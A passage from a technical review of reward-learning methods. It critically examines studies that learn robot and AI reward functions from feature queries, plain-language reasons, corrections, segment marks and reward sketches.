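To test the method on real language, the researchers took 20 reward functions from Lin and colleagues' flight data, along with the players' written descriptions. GPT-4, a language model, marked which of the eight features each description mentioned. The full method again learned more accurately from fewer examples than learning from choices alone. The swap rule evidently still works despite some omissions, perhaps because people leave out minor features more often than major ones. But the full method also used the per-feature answers,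 so this gain is weak evidence of how much the swaps contributed.

A later simulation study, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), compared six kinds of error-free feedback on ten control tasks and found that "descriptive preferences" were generally among the best. This result doesn't test feature queries, because the simulated user compares two clusters of similar states and actions and never judges a named feature such as speed.

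Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and assigned 12 to each of three query types: choices alone, choices with per-feature comparisons, and the full version with descriptions. Everyone answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions. The full version again produced the most accurate reward functions, especially when few features mattered.

The researchers gave participants each reward function, though, and trained them to calculate a mushroom's score from it. Participants were therefore not expressing their own tastes, and could look up whether colour mattered and which colour was best. The study shows that people can communicate a preference they already know exactly. Real users have to work out what they want, which makes both their per-feature answers and the inference from omissions less reliable.

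### How much effort the answers took

The researchers also timed the participants and asked them how easy it was to describe their preferences and how frustrated they felt. The table compares each richer version with choices alone. A positive t-statistic means the richer version was more burdensome, and a larger one means a bigger difference relative to the variation between people.

| Measure | Per-feature comparisons | Per-feature comparisons and descriptions |
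|---|---|---|
| Difficulty describing preferences | t = 2.31, p = 0.02 | t = 0.16, p = 0.43 |
| Frustration | t = 3.07, p = 0.01 | t = 0.87, p = 0.19 |
| Time | t = 1.86, p = 0.03 | t = 0.24, p = 0.41 |

Participants took longer to answer per-feature comparisons without descriptions and found them harder and more frustrating. The version with descriptions showed no significant increase on any measure, and Peng and colleagues conclude that rich queries need not significantly increase users' effort.

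That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. With 12 people per group, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. All three differences for the version with descriptions point towards more burden. The result for time is compatible with anything from about three-quarters of a standard deviation less to almost one standard deviation more. The paper gives no average times or ratings, so a designer can't convert this range into minutes. A workshop version of *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* goes further, describing participants as "equally able" to communicate their preferences, although one of the two tests behind that statement had a p-value of 0.08.

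The pattern is also hard to explain. According to the paper, participants in the full version answered everything the per-feature group answered and also wrote descriptions. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them, but these participants did both. Perhaps writing the description first made the other answers easier, or perhaps the 12 people in that group happened to be faster and more patient.

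The paper doesn't report a statistical test comparing the two richer versions directly. If answers varied about equally in all three groups, the table implies a t-statistic of roughly 1.6 for time, which could easily be chance, and 2.2 for frustration, which is borderline. The paper also lists 11 degrees of freedom, but two separate groups of 12 should give 22. Correcting this would not change which results in the table are significant. Until someone repeats the study with more people, a designer should assume that asking about every feature takes the user extra time, with or without a description.

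### Tests on people's own preferences

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) is a much larger study that avoids the problem of assigned preferences. In it, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, 20 times each. A language model had drawn up ten features for the dilemmas, such as privacy, and ten for the films, such as humour. For both dilemmas and films, one group only made choices. The program showed two other groups what each choice seemed to imply about the three features on which the options differed most, with statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One of these groups could accept or remove each statement, and the other could change it on a five-point scale with a neutral middle.

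Both designs let users say directly that a feature doesn't matter, so the learner doesn't have to infer this from an omission. They also ask about three features per pair instead of all ten. The program fills in an answer in advance, which saves effort but may lead people to accept answers they haven't thought about.

The researchers measured how often the learned preferences predicted choices not used in training. Compared with using the same people's choices alone, accepting or removing statements raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on the dilemmas but lowered it by 0.7 points on the films, a difference that could be chance. The five-point scale raised accuracy by 2.3 points on the dilemmas and 2.6 on the films. The feedback helped less as the number of choices used in training grew.

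These are modest gains for up to 60 extra judgements per person. In the groups that only made choices, using the language model's ten features instead of ten random combinations of the underlying data raised accuracy by 8.1 points on the dilemmas and 6.8 on the films, with no extra work for the user. So a designer should get the list of features right before asking people to rate them.

The gains also depended on how much weight the learner gave the feature answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose that setting after the experiment, using data from other participants. With the settings used during the experiment, the gains fell to 1.8 and 1.1 points on the dilemmas and to almost nothing on the films. They recommend a pilot of about 50 people for each new subject area.

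For the films, people who accepted or removed statements clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback, even though it predicted their choices no better. Approval of a learned profile is therefore poor evidence that the profile is more accurate. Median session times were about 14 minutes for the dilemmas and 10 for the films, but these figures pool all three groups, so they can't show whether spending the same time on more choices would have worked better.

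## Taking reasons in plain language

Most of the questions so far depend on a list of features that the designer and the user both understand. There may be no such list when a neural network computes the reward from camera images or joint positions. The user can then explain a choice most naturally in their own words, and the learner has to connect those words to what the network computes.

### When two explanations fit every choice

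In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm learning to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every pair shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the user always prefers the large red one. A reward function based on colour explains these choices as well as one based on size. The learner can then credit a property that merely accompanies the one that mattered, a problem researchers call causal confusion.

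Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of size and redness, the large red box scores 1 higher than the other box on each, and β = 1. The table gives the probability that the user prefers the large red box.

| Weights (size, redness) | Large red against small blue | Large blue against small red |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three weightings predict the same answers on the training pairs, so the expected information gain is zero however many times the user chooses. One pair with the colours swapped would help distinguish the weightings, and so would the reason "because it is larger". A designer who suspects colour can create the swapped pair, but camera images contain too many accidental patterns to check one by one.

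Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a large amount of data doesn't solve the problem. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained a reward function on 52,326 pairwise choices made by a program. A person would need more than 40 hours to make that many. The learned reward functions picked the better trajectory in 93% to 98% of new pairs. Yet an arm trained on one of them reached its target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. In a task where the robot had to scratch a person's itch, the success rates were 1% and 97%.

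The third task was feeding a person with a spoon. In most training trajectories the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. Both measures fall until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling after that, so the learned reward favoured moving the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, performance also fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs the researchers left in. High accuracy on pairs like the training pairs therefore gives a designer little assurance that the learned reward is correct.

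### Making the reason explain the choice

ReCouPLe, the method that Hwang and colleagues propose, uses a short reason to tell the network which explanation to learn. The user chooses between two trajectories and says why, for example "because it avoids collisions". A language model turns this sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It does the same for a description of the task, such as "pick up the cup". The researchers leave the language model unchanged and train only a second network, which turns each trajectory into a list of the same length. With φ for the trajectory, θ for the task and ψ for the reason, the reward is:

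r = φ · θ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's list into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

along the reason: φ∥ = [(φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)] ψ

remainder: φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward into r∥ and r⊥, which add up to the total. Training fits r∥ to the choice by putting only the difference between the two trajectories' r∥ values into the Bradley-Terry formula. A second term limits how much of the choice r⊥ can explain. In the equality version, this term is the squared difference between the trajectories' r⊥ values, so training pulls those values together.

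Suppose the network gives the chosen trajectory a lead of 1.2, all of it in r⊥ because the network relies on colour. Ordinary pairwise learning would predict the choice with 77% probability, for a loss of 0.26. In ReCouPLe, the lead in r∥ is zero, so the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The equality term adds a penalty proportional to 1.2², or 1.44. If the same lead moved into r∥, the loss would fall to 0.26 and the penalty would disappear.

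The more lenient inequality version lets r⊥ differ between the trajectories but trains the lead in r∥ to be larger than the lead in r⊥. It also keeps the ordinary loss on the total reward. Both versions cap r∥'s share of the reward so that the remainder can account for the rest of the task.

Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality version when a few recurring reasons explain most choices and the trajectories otherwise differ little. The inequality version suits data with many possible reasons and trajectories that differ in several ways that matter. For example, a user who prefers a drive for its clearance may also care that it was slower, but the equality version would train the network to ignore the difference in speed.

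Because r∥ equals (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / (ψ · ψ), it depends on how similar the reason's embedding is to the task's. If a reason has nothing in common with the task description, r∥ would be close to zero unless the network compensated with very large values. A designer should check this similarity before collecting thousands of reasons.

### What the reasons added

The researchers tested ReCouPLe on four simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to pick, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in Pick and Pull and always blue in Place and Push. A program generated 1,000 choices per task, each with the reason "the cube is larger". The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward function scored the correct trajectory higher, where guessing would give 0.50.

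| Method | Pick, two tasks | Place, two tasks | Pick, four tasks | Pull, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, each task alone | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Choices, tasks together | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Simple reason loss | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

With two training tasks, the equality version was clearly best. With four, its lead over the choices-only method on Pick shrank from 22 percentage points to about 7, and it did slightly worse than every other method on Pull. Training on more tasks had itself helped the choices-only method on Pick, perhaps because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. A designer who can vary the training data may therefore get part of the benefit without asking for reasons.

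The simple reason loss adapts the per-feature method of Peng and colleagues. It treats the reason's embedding as a feature and trains the reward model to score the chosen trajectory higher on it. This loss barely helped, because nothing stopped the reward from also using colour. Removing ReCouPLe's limit on r⊥ lowered average accuracy with swapped colours from 0.87 to 0.73 in the two-task setting, so most of the gain came from ruling out other explanations for the choice.

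The effect was larger when the network worked from images. On Pick, choices alone scored 0.17, so the reward function usually gave the wrong cube a higher reward because of its colour. The equality version scored 0.71 with two tasks and 0.96 with four. In another image test, the background colour matched the preferred trajectory during training, and the program gave four or five different reasons per task. The inequality version did best, scoring 0.79 and 0.90 on the two tasks, against 0.71 and 0.76 for the equality version and 0.23 and 0.11 for choices alone. These results support the advice on when to use each version.

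Reasons also helped on a task for which the network had no training choices. Hwang and colleagues trained the network on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall, then tested it on picking and placing without a wall. The equality version was right on 66% of pairs and the inequality version on 63%, compared with 55% for choices alone.

The user may not need to explain every choice. With reasons on only a quarter of the pairs, the equality version scored 0.78 on the two-task Pick test, close to the 0.82 it reached with reasons on all of them. Using sixteen different wordings of the reason raised the score to 0.87. On Pick, 200 pairs per task with reasons scored 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 2,000 pairs without them. On Place, the smaller set scored slightly lower, at 0.75 against 0.77. If each choice takes three to five seconds, giving reasons on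 Pick would save the user time even if each reason took 25 seconds to write.

But a program, rather than a person, made these choices and gave the reasons. In the cube tasks it repeated one correct reason for every pair, so the learner had little more to find out after reading it once. That probably explains why a quarter of the reasons worked nearly as well as all of them. In the puck tasks, the program calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the chosen trajectory, picked one with a softmax, and printed a prepared sentence for it. This is nearly the model of feature answers that Basu and colleagues used. The experiments show that a neural network can make good use of correct reasons, but the reasons people give may be vague, mistaken or invented.

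### Reasons from real people

In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), people typed their own reasons. Participants recruited online compared videos of a simulated robot moving among three people towards a goal. The analysis covered 40 participants, of whom 20 only chose between videos and 20 could also explain each choice in a text box. Each participant answered 20 queries, which gave 400 choices per group.

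GPT-4 read each explanation and matched it to a list of three features that participants never saw: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. It also judged whether the person was pleased or displeased with that feature and whether its value was high or low. If someone liked that the robot stayed far from people, the program found the part of the preferred video where that distance was greatest and trained the network to give that part a higher reward. The program thus uses the reason for a choice to estimate where the good behaviour occurred, but the user never confirms the estimate.

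The robot trained with explanations levelled off at a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for choices alone. Holk and colleagues matched the groups by number of choices and don't report how much longer the explanations took, so the gain per minute is unknown. Participants who stated a preference explained it 61% of the time. The missing explanations may not be a serious problem, since ReCouPLe worked well with reasons on only a quarter of the pairs.

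GPT-4's misreadings may matter more. It agreed with a human reader 86% of the time on which feature the person meant, 77% on whether the person was pleased, and 80% on whether the value was high or low. About 12% of the features it reported were ones the person hadn't mentioned. Speed caused the most trouble, perhaps because a fast robot reaches its goal sooner but feels less safe. The signs in the training formula are also worth checking before reimplementing the method, because minimising the formula as printed, with positive weights, would lower the reward on the good stretches and raise it on the bad ones.

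Nayak and colleagues, whose off-road robot learned from ticked reasons, avoid misreadings by offering fixed labels. But as with the simple reason loss, nothing in their method forces the reward to depend on the labels. The network also learns the labels only from the preferred path in each pair. If most people tick "safe clearance", the network can predict that label well by always giving it a high probability, without learning what safe clearance looks like.

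In that study, a robot trained only on the task reward reached the goal safely in 67.5% of runs, slightly more often than one that also used a reward learned from choices alone. Success improved only when the researchers added reasons or smoothing.

### Saying what should change

A user can also give a reason without making a choice. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the user watches one trajectory and says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove".

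The program first learns what such sentences mean. The researchers collect pairs of trajectories with sentences that describe how the second differs from the first, whether or not anyone would prefer the second. They train two networks so that the sentence's embedding, ψ, points in the same direction as the difference between the trajectories' embeddings, φ(B) − φ(A). The sum of a trajectory's embedding and a sentence's embedding, φ + ψ, then represents an improved version of the trajectory that no robot has carried out.

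Each answer gives the learner two kinds of comparison for the Bradley-Terry formula. The improved trajectory should score higher than the original. It should also score higher than versions improved by other sentences, because the user could have asked for those changes and didn't. This resembles the inference Peng and colleagues drew from omissions, but is safer because it treats an unmentioned change as less valuable rather than irrelevant.

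The reward function has to be non-linear for this to work well. With a linear reward, the gain from adding a sentence is w · ψ whatever trajectory the user saw, so "faster" after a slow trajectory and "slower" after a fast one would contradict each other. The researchers' neural network can represent a preference for a moderate speed.

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), the conference version of this work, describes a test with ten people and a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove. Each person answered 20 queries by typing a requested change and 20 by choosing between two trajectories, and half started with each method. After every five queries, they rated the trajectory that scored highest under the reward function learned so far.

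Typing took 11.3% less time per query than choosing, probably because the user watched one trajectory instead of two. Participants scored the language method 23.9% higher on average and rated the resulting trajectories significantly higher over the whole session. Nine of the ten called the language method time-efficient, compared with one for pairwise choice. But only six found it convenient, compared with eight for pairwise choice.

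This is better evidence for richer feedback than the earlier studies that matched methods only by number of queries, because extra time can't explain the advantage. But the same ten people had already practised giving language feedback in an earlier part of the study, and the program showed random pairs in the choice condition, which wastes some of the user's answers. In a third study, with another ten people, Hirota and colleagues found that selecting informative trajectories raised the language method's scores by a further 8.31% over random selection.

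The designer also has to do work in advance to save the user effort. Before the test, the researchers recorded 321 trajectories and prepared 496 sentences, based on the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. The reward function doesn't use this list directly, but the program can only interpret feedback about objects in its training data. The method therefore makes most sense when many users will teach the same robot, since they can all benefit from the same preparation.

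### Correcting or extending the feature list

Plain language can also change the list of features. *FLEX*, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), learns weights from demonstrations and features from the user's corrections. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance to a bowl. Removing irrelevant features helps reduce causal confusion, because the learner can no longer give them weight.

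In a simulated navigation test that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX achieved 0.99 of the possible reward, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features and 0.78 for a language model that rewrote the whole list in one step. Twelve people then typed five corrections for each of three methods, and rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance and on understanding their intent. The researchers told participants which preference to teach, and chose widely shared ones such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The system works less well for unusual personal preferences, where the language model's common sense is unreliable. It also ignores statements about how much a feature matters, such as "stay even further away", so the weights still have to come from demonstrations or choices.

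Researchers can also learn the missing feature from the choices themselves, without asking the user for anything extra. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues started with four hand-written driving features and added a fifth, computed by a small neural network. Fifteen drivers each made 100 choices for training and selecting the network and another 75 for testing it. The extra feature improved predictions by 2% to 21% for all but one driver, whose choices the four original features already predicted best.

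It also made the learned driving more personal. With the original features, the best drives for almost all participants were nearly identical, but adding the fifth feature produced visible differences. The new feature has no name, though, and Katz and colleagues had to plot it to see what it measured. For one driver, it combined staying on the road, driving straight, avoiding the other car and passing on its left. At first the feature didn't distinguish being ahead of the other car from being behind it, because the network received only the distance between them.

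A hundred choices take five to eight minutes at the usual speed, so learning a feature from them is a sensible first step when the pairs vary widely and the existing features predict a user's choices poorly. It can't resolve the red box example, because the learned feature could measure colour just as easily as size.

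## Having the user mark good and bad segments of one trajectory

Users who give a reason in words often leave out when the good or bad behaviour happened, so Holk and colleagues had to estimate the moment. In segment marking, the user instead watches one trajectory, cuts it wherever the behaviour changes between good and bad, and labels each piece. Someone who likes a drive's careful merge but not its harsh braking can mark the first as good and the second as bad.

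In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum learn a reward function from trajectory segments that the user marks as good or bad. Their method, ARC, also selects which trajectory to show the user. They object to pairwise choice because two trajectories can be hard to compare as wholes when each contains a different bad segment.

### Marking single actions

Judah, Roy and colleagues had tried something similar in 2010, in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*. Their users taught a program to command five soldiers against five enemies in a strategy game that moves too fast for most people to control well. Users could pause a battle, scroll back and forth, and mark actions as good or bad, including actions that a soldier could have taken but didn't.

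The program did not learn a reward function from these marks. It adjusted its policy, the rule that selects an action in each state, by minimising a loss:

loss = −Σ log(1 + π(good) − π(bad))

Here π(good) is the total probability the policy gives to the actions marked good in one state, π(bad) is the total for those marked bad, and the sum runs over all the states the user marked. Only the totals matter, so if two attacks are equally good, the policy can use either.

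Ten people new to the system each taught two versions of the program. One learned only from their marks, in a half-hour session. The other also practised by itself between rounds of marking, in an hour-long session. With marks alone, nine of the ten people trained a team that won with at least 50 hit points (units of health) to spare. Practice alone produced a narrow loss on one map and a win by only 12 points on the other, even after 500 battles. With marks and practice together, only six of the ten people reached the 50-point level. Users had to wait three to seven minutes for each round of practice, and most gave this version only about half as many marks. Some were frustrated when the soldiers seemed to ignore their advice after practice.

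The quality of the marks mattered more than their number. On one map, one user's 33 marks led to a 160-point win without any practice, while another user's 115 marks led to a 96-point loss. Judah and colleagues picked these two as the best and worst performers on that map, so the gap between typical users is probably smaller.

### What a mark tells the learner

In ARC, each step takes the label of its segment, so an eight-step trajectory with two cuts gives the learner eight labels. Neighbouring segments must have opposite labels, so the user only has to supply the two cuts and one label.

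An action counts as good here if no other action available in that state would lead to more reward in the long run. Braking hard to avoid a collision is good even if it feels unpleasant, and a pleasant burst of speed is bad if it makes the car miss its exit. Designers have to explain this to users, because many would otherwise mark the unpleasant moments as bad. Users also need some idea of what the car could have done instead. Pairwise choices and segment-by-segment comparisons of two trajectories both show them an alternative.

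Cui and Niekum write Q(s, a) for the long-run value of action a in state s, which is the reward now plus the discounted future reward if the machine acts as well as possible afterwards. For a candidate reward function R, the probabilities of the two labels are:

P(good, given R) = exp(α · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α · Q(s, b))

P(bad, given R) = 1 − P(good, given R)

The sum runs over every action b available in that state. The confidence parameter, α, plays the same role as the rationality parameter for choices. The learner multiplies these probabilities over all the labelled steps and updates its belief with Bayes' rule.

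Suppose the car has four possible actions in some state. Under one candidate reward function their values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and under another all four are equally good. The two candidates start out equally likely, and α = 2.

| Label | Probability if values are 1, 1, 0, 0 | Probability if all are equal | Belief in 1, 1, 0, 0 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, on the first action | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
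| Bad, on the first action | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Good, on the third action | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Bad, on the third action | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A good label moves the belief further than a bad one, whichever action receives it. Even if all the actions were equal, the formula would make three labels in four bad, so a bad label is not very surprising. A good label on one of the best actions is 1.76 times as likely under the first candidate as under the second, while a bad label on a poor action is only 1.25 times as likely.

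The table also shows a flaw in the formula. The first action is one of the two best, so a careful user would always call it good, but the formula gives that label a probability of only 0.44. Raising α never takes this probability above 0.50, because the softmax splits probability between tied actions. The softmax gives the chance that someone would choose this action, which is lower than the chance that the action is among the best. Judah and colleagues avoid the problem by judging each action separately, with one error rate for good marks and another for bad ones. Their model is safer for tasks where several actions are often equally good.

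Careless cuts can do more harm. Suppose a driver makes one mistake and then takes the best action in each of the next two steps, but the user marks all three steps as bad. If each state has one best action worth 1 and three others worth 0, the learner's belief in these true values, again compared with all actions being equal, falls from 0.50 to 0.15. The correct mark on the mistake is far too weak to outweigh the two wrong marks on the recovery. An interface should therefore make it easy to move a cut by a step or two.

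### How ARC selects a trajectory

With four actions at each of eight steps, there are 65,536 possible sequences from any starting point, too many to evaluate one by one. Picking the most informative action at each step would be quicker, but the robot might then oscillate between two places, and people would struggle to judge such behaviour. ARC instead considers only trajectories that would be optimal under some plausible reward function:

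1. The learner draws sample reward functions from its current belief and plans the best trajectory under each.
2. It goes through each of these trajectories step by step. For each step, it estimates how likely the user is to say "good" or "bad" and how far each label would move the belief, and weights each movement by the probability of the label.
3. It assumes that the user gives the expected label, adds it to the data, and continues to the next step.
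4. It adds up the gains, shrinking them by a further 10% at each step, and shows the user the trajectory with the highest total.

The learner measures the change in its belief with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Gains at later steps count for less because their estimates rest on guesses about the earlier labels. By the eighth step, a gain counts for slightly less than half of what it would at the first.

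These calculations are slow. The learner can't compute the new belief directly, so it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that repeatedly makes a small change to a reward function and keeps or rejects the change depending on how well the result explains the labels. After every change, the program has to work out the best policy again. ARC needs two such runs for each step of every candidate trajectory, one for each label, so a single eight-step trajectory requires 16 runs. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) reports that ARC took more than 14 minutes to select one trajectory on a grid of only 64 cells.

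### Tests with a simulated user

Cui and Niekum tested ARC mainly on 8×8 grids in which a robot moves up, down, left or right. Each cell had a random set of features, and each feature had a random weight. They ran 100 experiments for each of four feature counts (8, 16, 32 and 48). A program with access to the true reward function marked the trajectories, and needed about two cuts for eight steps on average.

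The researchers compared ARC with randomly generated trajectories and with active sampling, an earlier method that asks the user to demonstrate the best action in separate states. Each round, active sampling picked the eight states where it was least sure what the user would do. The researchers expected active sampling to learn faster per round, because a demonstration always identifies a good action, whereas most actions in a typical state are bad.

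After four rounds, ARC did better than random trajectories but worse than active sampling. By the twelfth round, it did almost as well as active sampling on grids with many features and slightly better on grids with few. ARC did best when the researchers compared the methods by effort instead of rounds, because it needed only two or three segments where active sampling needed eight demonstrations.

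The second result depends on the measure of effort, which counted each cut, label and demonstration as one unit and left out the time spent watching the trajectory. Real users might find it harder to name the best action in an isolated state than to place a cut, which would favour ARC. But they would also have to watch the whole trajectory, perhaps several times, to find where the cut belongs.

The researchers also added 10%, 20% or 40% noise to the labels on grids with 16 features. Noise could hurt performance, but at 40% the learner did better with a lower α. In the four-action example, the probability of a mistaken good label on a poor action is 0.06 when α is 2 and about 1 in 44,000 when α is 10. At α = 100, the highest setting in the noise test, one such mistake would effectively rule out the true reward function. A designer working with real people should therefore start with a low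 α.

In a second task, a robot learned where to place an object relative to two others on a table, using 32 features such as "one step left of object A". After about five rounds, ARC had learned a better policy than both other methods, and its estimate of the reward was less uncertain. One of the four true reward functions made several actions equally good in some states, and active sampling could not collect all of these actions because it gets one action per query.

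A simulated user marked these trajectories, and the researchers left a study with real people for later. The simulated user always knew the best action in every state, which might be what a person would find hardest. The researchers also didn't include pairwise choice among the baselines. ARC's lead over random trajectories shows that careful selection helps once a designer has decided to use segment marking, but the experiments don't show whether to choose segment marking over pairwise choice.

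### Faster queries about risky behaviour

A user won't wait 14 minutes between questions. Brown and colleagues select a trajectory in about a hundredth of a second by looking for where the robot's current policy could do badly. The learner plans this policy using its best guess at the reward function. For each starting state, it then uses samples from its belief about the reward function to estimate how much reward the policy might lose compared with the best one. It selects the state where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest and shows the user what the robot would do from there. The user marks this trajectory as in ARC.

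On 8×8 grids with 48 features, the faster method learned less per trajectory than ARC but more than random selection. Its lead over random selection was small, perhaps because nearly every trajectory on these grids was informative. The lead was larger on a grid the researchers designed to have only a few informative starting states. For real users, the faster method's speed probably matters more than learning less from each trajectory. If marking takes 30 seconds, a user could mark 28 trajectories in the time ARC needs to select one.

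The method also provides a stopping rule. The designer sets a tolerance, such as 5% of the best achievable reward, and the questions end when the estimated loss from every starting state is below it. ARC's information gain has no comparable practical meaning, so the designer has to guess when the user has given enough feedback.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a weakness in the selection rule. A high risk at one state may come from a decision much later, in which case a question about the first state would miss the real problem. Their objection concerns requests for demonstrations. It is weaker for segment marking, because the user also sees the steps that follow, but it still applies if the dangerous decision comes after the clip ends.

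### When a mark describes total reward

A user who ignores ARC's definition may give a segment a thumbs-up simply because it was enjoyable overall. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study this kind of verdict mathematically. In their model, the program cuts each trajectory into equal segments, and the chance of a thumbs-up rises with the segment's total reward:

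P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−total reward of the segment))

This curve is nearly flat at both ends. If one drive has a total reward of 8 and another 6, both get a thumbs-up more than 99.7% of the time, so the learner can hardly tell them apart from the verdicts. If each drive is cut into four equal parts, the rewards per segment are 2 and 1.5, and the chances of a thumbs-up are 88% and 82%. The learner can then distinguish the drives after a reasonable number of verdicts.

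Du and colleagues prove that regret can fall exponentially as the number of segments grows. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the result to rewards that are weighted sums of features, as in most of the methods here. They show that no method can avoid a worst-case regret proportional to:

exp(H · r / 2m) · √(K · m)

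H is the number of steps, r the largest reward per step, m the number of segments and K the number of trajectories. With eight steps and rewards of up to 1, going from one verdict per trajectory to four cuts this figure about tenfold. If the user instead gave one verdict on each of four whole trajectories, the average regret per trajectory would only halve. By this measure, splitting a trajectory is a much better use of the user's answers than showing more trajectories, if the total reward is large enough to reach the flat part of the curve.

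The advantage disappears if the user can give each segment a numerical score instead of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both papers find that the number of segments then makes little difference, because a total score doesn't flatten out at the extremes. Liu and colleagues also considered varying the cuts according to what happens in the trajectory, but equal segments gave the best guarantee. The program chooses the cuts in their setting. When users place them, as in ARC, the position of a cut also gives information about where the behaviour changed.

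### People marking the decisive moment

*Beyond Success* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used segments marked by human annotators to study robot arms that complete a task clumsily, for instance by dropping a ketchup bottle into a basket from too high. The study used 327 demonstrations of eight simulated tasks. Annotators looked for the short segment that determined the quality of the movement, such as the release of the bottle, and marked whether the robot had handled it properly. Several raters checked the marks, and 148 demonstrations received a positive mark, each mark covering 25 frames.

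The team used the marks to train a critic, a neural network that estimates how well an action will turn out. The robot's control program stayed the same. When the critic's estimate changed sharply, the robot generated several possible movements and used the one the critic scored highest.

| Training for the critic | Tasks completed properly |
|---|---|
| No critic | 49.8% |
| Success or failure at the end of each demonstration | 56.8% |
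| Marks on the decisive moment | 67.2% |

Each figure comes from 400 attempts, so the 10-point difference between the two critics is unlikely to be due to chance in the test runs. But the marks indicated where the important moment was and also recorded quality, whereas the end-of-demonstration labels recorded only success. Every demonstration in the original collection counted as a success, so the critic could hardly learn from those labels to tell a neat placement from a clumsy one. Measuring the value of location alone would require comparing the marks with a single quality rating for each whole demonstration.

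On a physical arm, the critic trained on marks raised the rate across six tasks from 34.3% with no critic to 58.0%, but it wasn't compared with any other critic there. Mao and colleagues don't report how long the marking took.

### Drawing a score over time

Good and bad labels don't show how good or bad a moment was. In reward sketching, the user draws a curve under a video, and its height at each moment shows how close the robot is to finishing the task. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for a robot arm that lifts and stacks objects. As the user moves the mouse, the screen shows the matching frame, and a green band at the top is reserved for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. One person can score hundreds of frames a minute this way.

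Annotators agreed well about which moments in a video were better than others, but not about the overall scale. One person might score a moment 0.6 and another 0.4. The researchers therefore trained the reward network to rank frames in the same order as the sketch rather than reproduce the scores, using pairs of frames from the same video whose scores differed by more than 0.2. They separately trained it to recognise frames that showed success. One sketch can yield many pairwise comparisons. A 20-second video at ten frames a second contains 19,900 pairs of frames, although these carry far less information than 19,900 separate answers would.

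For the three main tasks, annotators drew 894, 1,201 and 585 sketches. The trained network then scored hundreds of hours of older recordings, from which the robot learned without further practice. It lifted a familiar block in 80% of trials, stacked one block on another in 60%, and lifted a cloth in 74%. The block figures come from only ten starting positions each. When the network gave high scores to unwanted behaviour, an annotator sketched some of those episodes and the team retrained the network, usually two or three times per task. In a separate experiment, the robot learned to plug in a USB key with a success rate above 80% within eight hours. It started from 100 demonstrations with sketches, and a person added about 65 more sketches as it learned.

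Cabi and colleagues did not compare sketching with pairwise choice, but a later project gives some idea of how long sketching takes. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), a paid contractor drew 500 sketches for short clips in eight hours, producing about 20,000 scores. That is nearly a minute per sketch and about 40 scores a minute, much slower than the rate Cabi and colleagues report. The contractor could have made 12 to 19 pairwise choices in the time each sketch took, at three to five seconds per choice.

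Sketching also suits only tasks where people can look at two moments and say which is closer to the goal, such as stacking blocks. Cabi and colleagues expect it to be hard to use where variable speed matters, or for repetitive movements such as walking. It is a poor fit for driving style because a careful drive and a reckless one can make the same progress towards the destination.

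## Comparing two trajectories segment by segment

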